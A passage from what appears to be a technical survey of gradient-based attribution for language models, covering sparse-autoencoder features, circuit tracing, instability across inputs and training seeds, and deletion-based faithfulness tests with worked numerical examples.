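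Using phrases as features would make the blocks larger. Two tokens with gradient norms of 3 and 4 make a phrase with a norm of 5, so the phrase could pass a threshold of 4.5 that neither token passes. Longer phrases would have an advantage unless the penalty grew with their length. Someone would also have to choose the phrases. In the Captum library, the user makes this choice, and might treat a person's name, city and occupation as three separate features. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) argues that highlighting single tokens often can't explain a model's behaviour, and cites work that combines token scores into scores for grammatical units.

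*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) groups scores more coarsely, by whole text. It gives a model many short texts in one prompt and aggregates the magnitudes of the gradient-times-input scores within each text. Using magnitudes stops positive and negative scores from cancelling but, like taking a norm, hides which label each text pushed the answer towards. The paper treats the resulting profiles as descriptive, not causal.

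Leaving out a group of tokens also changes the explanation, as in the "Le chien est noir" example. Nguyen measured how Integrated Gradients divides attribution among all earlier tokens when a model answers a question. The model's own generated tokens received 29% and the question received 25%, so nearly half went to the rest of the prompt.

### Features that a second network learns

Words are units that people recognise, but they don't describe what a model computes in its middle layers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better units by rewriting an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

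$$a = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. (Autoencoders usually add a constant vector as well.) If $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to $a$, the chain rule gives feature $i$ the derivative $g\cdot d_i$. Its gradient-times-input score is $f_i\,(g\cdot d_i)$, and

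$$g\cdot a = \sum_i f_i\,(g\cdot d_i) + g\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The autoencoder divides the activation's score without changing the total, but different dictionaries can divide it differently. Suppose $a = (3, 1)$ and $g = (1, 2)$. The total is then 5.

| Dictionary | How it rewrites $a$ | Feature scores | Score of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 0 |
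| C | 3 × (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |

Dictionaries A and B both reproduce the activation perfectly, but they give different scores to a feature they share, the direction (1, 0). Dictionary C leaves an error of (0, 1), which is only 10% of the activation's squared length but accounts for 40% of the total score. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features explain most of the output, because the output may be very sensitive to the direction of the error.

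*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues) uses this decomposition to build a graph of how features affect each other and the output. It estimates each feature's effect with attribution patching or Integrated Gradients, and includes the reconstruction errors as separate nodes. These error nodes let the graph account for the model's actual computation, but they have no interpretation, so a large score on one shows only that something important happened at that point.

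Zhang and Wang found in tests on GPT-2 that first-order estimates can be very accurate for such features. Accurate estimates are harder to get when one feature is used to explain another in a later layer, because the path then runs through the later autoencoder's encoder, which computes $f_i$ with a ReLU or by keeping only the most active features. Zhang and Wang note that this step adds its own curvature, but they leave measuring it to future work. A feature that is switched off also has a zero gradient, so the scores can't show which earlier features kept it off.

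Circuit tracing avoids much of the curvature by changing the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a block's output through sparse features. It then holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt being explained. The remaining calculation between active features is linear, so each connection's score is exact within the altered model.

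That exactness has two drawbacks. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. The replacement model can also behave differently from the original. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error terms back restores the original output on a given prompt, but those terms are themselves unexplained.

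Nguyen found that a similar restriction helps with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. When the model selected sub-networks afresh at every step of the path, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores differed greatly from the change in output. Holding the selection fixed reduced the gap substantially, but the scores then left out the effect of which sub-networks were selected.

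*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, and computes attributions between the resulting subcomponents. For each pair, it multiplies the derivative of the later subcomponent's activation by the earlier one's activation and by a measure of the earlier one's causal importance. It then sums these products over a dataset and rescales them so that subcomponents with different activity levels are comparable. Attributions from different texts can cancel in this sum. A connection with an attribution of +4 on one text and −4 on another totals 0, even though it matters on both, so the paper also computes a version that ignores the signs.

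### Whether two autoencoders give the same explanation

Dictionaries A and B differ by design, but training can produce the same kind of difference by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features varied more from run to run than those that use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

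They compared features, not attributions, so 30% isn't the rate at which two explanations would agree. The features with high scores on a given prompt might match more or less often than the rest. Groups of features may also agree where single features don't. For example, the two features' scores add up to 5 in both dictionary A and dictionary B. To test a claim that one particular feature caused an output, a researcher could repeat the attribution with a second dictionary and check whether a feature active on the same texts gets a similar score.

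## How explanations move when the input or the training run changes

Swapping a word for a synonym, or retraining a classifier from a different random start, often leaves nearly all predictions unchanged but can still change the attributions a lot, partly because of the curvature of the model's function.

### From curvature to instability

Let $g$ be the gradient at the input $x$ and $H$ the Hessian there. After a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings, the gradient becomes

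$$\nabla F(x+\delta) \approx g + H\delta.$$

If $H\delta$ is parallel to $g$, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor and the map keeps its shape. This always happens in a two-class piecewise linear classifier, where the Hessian of the loss is a multiple of $gg^{\top}$. With $p$ as the label's probability,

$$g + H\delta = \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,g\cdot\delta\right)g.$$

In the classifier for "superb, slow", replacing "slow" with "sluggish", whose embedding is (1, −1.5), lowers the margin from 3 to 2. The formula predicts that the gradient of the loss will grow by a factor of 1.95, but it grows by 2.51 because the Hessian changes along the way. Each word's raw gradient norm therefore more than doubles, but the two norms remain equal. Gradient times input for the second word also changes relative to "superb", as it should, because "sluggish" contributes −2 to the margin, while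 "slow" contributed −1.

When the relative sizes of the gradients change in a two-class deep text model, the cause must be curved logits or a move into another linear region. With three or more classes, the loss can also change these relative sizes. Zhang and Wang point out that the standard parts of a transformer are smooth, except for normalisation at zero variance. A transformer with smooth activation functions therefore has no sharp borders between regions, and all of this instability comes from curvature.

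A function of three word features shows what curved logits can do:

$$F = x_1(x_2 - x_3) + x_2 + x_3.$$

With all three features at 1, the output is 2 and the gradient-times-input scores are 0, 2 and 0. Setting the first feature to 0 leaves the output at 2, as its score of 0 implies, but the other two scores become 1 and 1 because the first word controls how the model uses the others. The Hessian predicts this shift exactly. Deletion confirms both sets of scores. When the first word is present, only deleting the second changes the output, and when it is absent, deleting either of the other two changes the output by the same amount.

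*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) measures this kind of sensitivity as the ratio of the change in an explanation to how perceptible the change in the text is. With distance in embedding space as the denominator instead, the ratio for a gradient map under tiny changes could not exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian.

### Removing words until one or two are left

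Feng, Wallace and colleagues gave an early demonstration of such shifts in text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient-times-input score as long as the prediction stays the same. They applied it to questions about a passage (SQuAD), questions about an image, and sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

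The inputs shrank to an average of about two words. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores on SQuAD, by contrast, fell from 81 with the original questions to 32 with the reduced ones.

Feng and colleagues report that deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect selected the same words for removal, so these removals are not an artefact of the gradient. Removing "Broncos" from a question about where the team practised barely changed the model's confidence, so a low score for "Broncos" was faithful, even though it looks implausible. Further training that encouraged uncertainty on reduced inputs raised the average reduced length on SQuAD from 2.3 to 5.0 words without hurting accuracy, which also suggests that the problem lies in the model.

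Feng and colleagues also tracked the scores of the remaining words. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although they had removed only the lowest-scoring word. The removed word hardly affects the output but strongly affects the other words' scores, as $x_1$ does in the three-word function, an effect they call second-order sensitivity. They computed these scores by deletion, so errors in a gradient estimate can't explain the shift.

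### Synonyms and paraphrases

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for synonym swaps that change an explanation as much as possible without changing the model's predicted label. Their algorithm starts with the most important words, tries up to 50 close neighbours for each, and keeps the candidate whose importance scores differ most from the original's. Each swap must preserve the part of speech and keep the sentence's embedding similar. When the search had changed under 10% of the words on average, the rank correlation with the original scores fell by more than 20% for Integrated Gradients and for LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs on altered texts.

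This measures a worst case, because the search picks word swaps for how much they change the explanation. It also keeps only the predicted label fixed, so the model's confidence can change. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the confidence in "negative" falls from 98% to 57%, so the explanation should change too. The first swap, from "tedious" to "exasperating", is better evidence of fragility, because it moved the centre of the scores by 0.82 of a token position while the confidence fell only to 97%.

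Even that figure can mislead, because the centre is an average of token positions weighted by their scores, and the scores can be negative. Scores of +1 and −0.9 at positions 1 and 2 put the centre at −8, outside the sentence. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) likewise reports that Integrated Gradients explanations changed greatly under synonym swaps and misspellings.

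Ordinary paraphrases are a milder test, and the evidence on them comes from attribution research more broadly. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that paraphrasing film-review sentences lowered BERT's explanation-stability score from 0.110 to 0.095. Scores varied much more between models. On the original sentences, DistilBERT scored 0.006 and RoBERTa scored 0.200.

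The size of the feature also affects how much an explanation changes. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) traces safety failures in conversations back to the user turns, and the spans within them, that contain the evidence. When each user turn was paraphrased independently, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall against the evidence labels, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for turns but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for spans. The assistant's replies were unchanged, so some may no longer have fitted the reworded messages, which could explain part of the fall.

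### Retraining from another random seed

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) varied the training run and kept the input fixed. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above a pretrained encoder. Across four datasets and four encoders, the two classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions. For texts where the predictions agreed, the researchers compared the two classifiers' top 25% of tokens using the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either.

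They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose upper layers had random, untrained weights. A final measure, infidelity, is the share of tokens they had to replace, starting with the highest-scoring, before the prediction changed. A lower share is better. The table averages the results across all 16 combinations.

| Method | Overlap, two trained models | Overlap, trained and untrained | Infidelity |
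| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% | 48% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 27% |
| Random scores | – | – | 62% |

An overlap of 68% means the two lists share about 80% of their tokens, and 56% means they share a little over 70%. Random lists would overlap by about 14%. The lists for a single sentence can differ much more than these averages suggest. Two models that both classified a film review as positive each highlighted six tokens, but only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists. One list also included "suspense" and "heart", and the other "substance" and "movie".

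The middle column is more worrying for gradient norms. A trained classifier's map resembled an untrained copy's as much as it resembled another trained classifier's, so much of the agreement must come from something other than what the upper layers learned. However, the comparison favours the untrained copy, which kept the first classifier's entire encoder, whereas training could also change the last two encoder layers differently in each of two trained classifiers.

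Agreement between seeds is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Integrated Gradients agreed less across seeds than the gradient norm but had lower infidelity. KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions from outputs on many partly masked texts, agreed about as much as the gradient norm and had by far the lowest infidelity. It had an advantage in this test because it hides words the same way the infidelity measure does.

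Changing the pretraining seed is a harder test. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models pretrained from different seeds and found that gradient-based scores agreed less across models than scores from its own method, which tracks how layers mix information between tokens. Scoring larger features may help, since *More Than Words* (2021) found that sentence scores agreed more across seeds than token scores in most of its tests. Part of such a gain can be due to chance, because two random choices of one sentence out of four match 25% of the time, while random token lists overlap by 14%.

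### Circuits across prompts and settings

The same tests apply to scores for internal components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits made of connections between components in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They applied attribution patching to the connections, with and without Integrated Gradients, on the name-swap, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks.

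The exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean, so a connection's importance varies even without estimation error. With first-order estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The estimates had a smaller absolute spread than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor, so their relative variation was greater.

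Scores vary so much between prompts that a score from one is a poor guide to the next, but averaging over prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Errors matter most for connections with scores near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit, because a small error can determine whether they appear in it.

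Méloux and colleagues then changed the prompts and used Integrated Gradients to find circuits again. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
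| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the explanations more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism persists under rewording, while individual connections vary with the sample. But they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the averages for resampling and rewording cover different sets of tasks.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration found 10 connections and the reference configuration found 28. They shared only three, an overlap of 0.086, yet their circuit errors were nearly equal, at 20% and 19%. Two largely different circuits can evidently reproduce the behaviour about equally well, so there is little reason to call either one *the* mechanism. The two configurations also replaced activations in different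 ways, which changes the causal question.

The low overlaps on the name-swap task are weaker evidence that explanations are unstable. Two circuits for that task had an overlap of 0.071, but each disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained the model's behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and they tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their resampling average of 0.561 is well below that. They warn that instability doesn't prove that several true circuits exist, since better estimates or more data might reduce it.

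### A guarantee against edits to the prompt set

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build resampling into the search itself:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability $q$ and run the discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each connection appears.
3. Include a connection if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if the share of votes against it is, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

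The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the prompt set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. With probability at least $q^r$, the random deletions remove every edited prompt, and the discovery method then sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore lower a connection's expected share of the votes by at most $1-q^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half if $\tau - (1-q^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives the largest number of edits that the guarantee covers:

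$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log q} \right\rfloor.$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits, which by this formula requires deleting almost 99% of the prompts on each run.

Their theorem is that an included connection stays included, but the formula guarantees only that the majority stays on the same side. Suppose the discovery method selects a connection whenever at least one prompt survives. With six prompts, the connection's share of the votes is $1-0.6^6$, or 95.3%, so it enters the circuit. Removing one prompt lowers the share to 92.2%, which is below the threshold, so the procedure abstains. The circuit has changed after a single edit, which is within the supposedly safe limit.

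The empirical results don't depend on that wording. On three GPT-2 small tasks, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary Integrated Gradients circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On a shifted version of a harder name-swap task, they raised accuracy from 85% to 91%. These figures are favourable because Anani and colleagues tuned $q$ and $\tau$ for each task and report the best configuration. Their main experiment on how much circuits overlap when rediscovered on shifted data used images rather than text.

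Anani and colleagues motivate their method partly with Méloux and colleagues' evidence that circuits change markedly under paraphrase, but paraphrasing was the mildest change in the table above. The guarantee doesn't address the larger problem of settings, because each choice of estimator or replacement value could produce a different certified circuit.

### Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

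For word scores, the usual way to reduce instability is to average. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the embeddings $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla F(x+\varepsilon_k).$$

Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input approximates the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at $x$ is the average of $F$ over the noise. If no gradient of $F$ is longer than $G$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the averaged gradient changes by at most about $0.8G/\sigma$ per unit of movement in the input. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this bound. The bound guarantees that the averaged gradient is steady under small input changes, but not that it is faithful to the original model.

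Smoothing helps when the gradient contains ripples that hardly affect the output. The function $F(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is always within 0.01 of $x$, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the gradient over copies of $x$ with added noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ gives 1, which describes the effect of a substantial change to $x$ much better. This takes many samples, because the average is typically off by about 2.2 with 10 samples, and reducing that error to 0.1 takes around 5,000.

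Averaging gradients over too much noise produces a stable but wrong attribution. For $F(x) = |x|$ at $x = 0.5$, gradient times input gives 0.5, exactly the fall in output when $x$ becomes zero. With $\sigma = 2$, the averaged gradient times input gives only 0.10, because many of the noisy inputs are negative, where the slope is $-1$ instead of $1$.

In the tests by Zafar and colleagues, SmoothGrad with 10 samples made almost no difference, lowering average infidelity from 48% to 47% and agreement between seeds from 68% to 67%. They chose the noise level with the lowest infidelity, and the scores at their smallest level were almost identical to the plain gradient's, so SmoothGrad could hardly have done worse than the plain gradient. The experiment gives little reason to think that smoothing makes explanations of text classifiers more faithful. It doesn't test the stability of explanations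 when the input changes, which smoothing should improve according to the mathematics.

### Telling a faulty method from a changed model

Deleting the same words before and after a change can help show why the attribution scores shifted. If the measured effects of deletion also shift, as in the three-word function, the model is using the words differently and a faithful explanation has to change. If the scores change sharply but the deletion effects don't, as with the ripples, the attribution method is causing the shift.

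When features are redundant, retrained models can make the same predictions using different features. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and one model computes $2x_1$ while another computes $2x_2$. The models agree on every example, but the faithful scores at (1, 1) are 2 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 2 for the second. A method that gave both models the same scores would be stable but wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its preliminary test of attention scores in text, 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had unstable rankings across five fine-tuning runs.

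Changing how a model is trained can also make its explanations agree more across seeds. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), training meant to improve robustness raised the average overlap between explanations across four seeds from 0.36 to 0.49, with the same attention-based scoring method. This suggests that some of the instability came from the models, although the training also used explanations as a guide, so it may have stabilized the scores directly.

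Repeated text causes a related problem in long prompts. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, warn that scores can look stable while crediting redundant passages. They propose scoring each passage by the information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. When two passages give the same information, they want the first to get the credit and the second almost none. But their formula gives exact duplicates zero each, because either copy makes the other unnecessary. They also claim that adding redundant text leaves the existing scores unchanged, but copying the only useful passage cuts its score to zero.

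An explanation can also stay stable because of a bias unrelated to the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found gradient explanations that favoured function words at the start of a sentence and ignored the words relevant to the task. Such explanations could change little even after many synonym swaps later in the sentence. Unchanged predictions do not show that the gradients are reliable either. Sinha and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that someone can manipulate a model to give misleading gradients while keeping its predictions the same.

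## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests show

A stable explanation can still be wrong, so researchers test faithfulness more directly. They change the input or part of the model and check whether the output changes as the attribution scores imply.

### Deletion tests

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words with the highest scores, often the top 20%. The two standard measures are

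$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. As before, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. The table shows both scores for the two-word classifier on "superb, slow", with zeros in place of a deleted word.

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
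| superb | 0.953 − 0.269 = 0.684 | 0.953 − 0.982 = −0.029 |
| slow | 0.953 − 0.982 = −0.029 | 0.953 − 0.269 = 0.684 |

Both measures favour highlighting "superb". Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier becomes more confident without "slow".

### Text unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the model's training data. The prediction may then show how the model handles damaged text, not what it relied on in the original.

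*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a positive film review that reads "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and masking them lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking more words then raises it to 94.8% when only "words" is left. The paper defines fidelity as one minus the average share of words that must be masked before the prediction changes. Here the prediction never changes, so the explanation gets the worst possible score.

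The problem is worse when researchers use such scores to compare models. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers detected toxicity about equally well (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7), but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's prediction never changed during masking for 86% of comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. BERT must have classified most of them as toxic once enough words were masked, and these errors raised its fidelity score. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can compare explanations of one model but can't show which of two models is easier to interpret.

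One reply to the objection is to fine-tune the model on damaged text before testing it, as a method called F-Fidelity does. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one in use. Their own framework, ICE, leaves the model alone and runs the test with two ways of removing words. One deletes the words outside the explanation, and the other, retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset. ICE measures how much of the prediction survives,

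$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ its score when only the explanation is intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ its score for an empty text. It then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of words of the same size and reports how many of them the explanation beats.

In one example, the explanation of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50.

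| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the prediction that survives | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 92% | 68% |

Infill preserves the length of the text, but it only partly addresses the objection, because "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive". The 92% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because beating 46 of 50 random sets gives a p-value of $(1+4)/(50+1)$, or about 0.098, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

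Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. For attention scores, switching between deletion and infill as the way to remove words moved 5 of 28 results across their threshold for evidence of faithfulness. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion and 42.6% under infill. Gradient scores for the same model and data hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). Neither deletion nor infill is consistently stricter, since infill usually gave the higher figures on long film reviews.

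The comparison with random words also showed that 18 of 56 explanations did worse than chance under deletion. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations, half of all the gradient results. Some beat nearly 50% of random sets, so their shortfall could be noise, but GPT-2's gradients on sentence pairs beat only 29.5%. Raw scores can be misleading without this comparison. In a related test on reasoning steps, one Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but removing almost any steps would have changed the output about as much, and the highlighted steps beat only 19% of random selections.

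### Soft deletion and the amount of text removed

Another reply to the objection is to delete words less abruptly. Zhao and Shan do this with Soft-NS and Soft-NC, the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes both as treating each word's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, while Soft-NC removes each embedding with probability $s_i$.

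Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ and $\Delta_0$ be the changes in the output distribution after this random keeping, after this random removal, and after setting every embedding to zero. The scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

The test measures each change as a Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is softer because it uses the whole range of scores instead of a cutoff, but each sampled text still contains embeddings of zeros, which may never have occurred in the model's training.

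Huang and Chan point out that the size of a method's scores determines how much text remains. A method with a higher average score keeps more words in the Soft-NS test and removes more in the Soft-NC test, and both can raise its result. The two-word classifier shows how large this effect can be. The table averages over all possible random deletions.

| Scores for "superb" and "slow" | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
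| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Halving both scores keeps the relative importance of the words the same but halves both results. Scoring every word 1 gives a perfect Soft-NS, although that explanation contains no information. Rankings based on these metrics, including the one that put HETA first, may therefore partly reflect the scale of the methods' scores.

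Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores for a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. Every method then keeps or removes the same expected number of words, and researchers can repeat the test for different values of $\pi$. The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of scale. With $\pi = 0.5$, the scores 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same, but 0.4 and 0.1 become about 0.65 and 0.35. The second pair's Soft-NC rises to 0.85, still below the first pair's 1.07. Rescaling every method's scores to the same maximum first would solve this.

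The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, a gradient method for generating models. An attention layer's output at the last position is a sum $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the vector copied from token $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its attention weight. If $w$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that output, the layer's score for token $i$ is

$$\max(0,\ \lambda_i\, w\cdot v_i).$$

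Apart from the maximum, this is gradient times input, with the token's contribution to the attention output as the feature. Grad-ELLM then replaces $\lambda_i$ with the similarity between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because softmax weights are often concentrated on a few tokens. Similarities of 10, 5 and 0 correspond to attention weights of 0.993, 0.007 and nearly 0, but to rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0. A token that gets almost no attention can therefore have half the weight of the token that gets nearly all of it.

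On Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well on the corrected Soft-NC, but no method was consistently best on the corrected Soft-NS. Since Huang and Chan designed both the method and the metric, tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

### Checking the sign

Grad-ELLM sets negative scores to zero, so it can't identify words that count against a prediction. Deletion metrics often fail to expose such errors, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test takes the feature $x^*$ with the largest absolute score, removes it, and measures the change in confidence:

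$$\Delta C = p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*).$$

The explanation fails if the confidence rises despite a positive score or falls despite a negative one. Most of the nine methods tested across nine datasets were prone to this error. Raw attention, which is never negative, was among the worst, but multiplying it by its gradient greatly reduced the failures.

The test checks only one feature per input. Scores of +4 for "superb" and +1 for "slow" would pass, although "slow" has the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues also used older recurrent and convolutional text classifiers and models that answer questions about images, so their failure rates don't carry over to current language models.

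### Shortcuts and needles with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task in which they know what the model has to use. In an early example, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label. A faithful method should rank that word highly once the classifier has learned to rely on it. They found that settings other researchers had dismissed as inferior could be better at exposing shortcuts. However, a single decisive word is easy to find, and finding it doesn't show that a method can explain a prediction that depends on many weak clues.

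Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), use a known answer to test attribution in long prompts. They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in irrelevant text and ask for the password. After checking that the model answers correctly, they measure the hit ratio, which is the share of total attribution that goes to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B and, in brackets, each result as a multiple of what equal scores would give.

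| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.50% | 1.88% |
| Gradient norm | 11.49% (1.5×) | 2.28% (1.2×) |
| Gradient times input | 12.20% (1.6×) | 1.68% (0.9×) |
| AT2, which learns from attention weights | 21.15% (2.8×) | 6.62% (3.5×) |
| ABO, the paper's own method | 41.75% (5.6×) | 18.83% (10.0×) |

Gradient methods assigned almost 90% of their attribution to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and about 98% at 4,000. With Mistral-7B at 10,000 tokens, every existing method assigned more than 94% to irrelevant text. Function words and punctuation often received high scores.

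The decline with length occurs partly because a longer prompt has more irrelevant tokens to share the total. Compared with giving every token an equal score, AT2 improved as the text grew, as did both gradient methods on Mistral. On that model, gradient times input rose from 1.9 times the equal-scores result at 1,000 tokens to 2.5 times at 10,000.

An attribution method can rank every relevant token first and still have a low hit ratio. If 75 relevant tokens score 1 each and 3,925 irrelevant ones score 0.05 each, the relevant tokens have only 28% of the total score. A pruning test in the same paper avoids this problem by using only the ranking. It removes the lowest-scoring tokens and measures Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a multiple-choice task.

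| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

The gradient norm worked nearly as well as the other methods for choosing which half of the text to discard, but much worse for finding the essential 5%.

ABO, short for Attention Bias Optimization, adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention score of each input token in every head and layer. It then searches for the values that minimise

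$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $y$ is the output token and the second term discourages large adjustments. The optimised $\alpha_i$ are the attribution scores. This requires a separate optimisation for each explanation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the results vary between runs.

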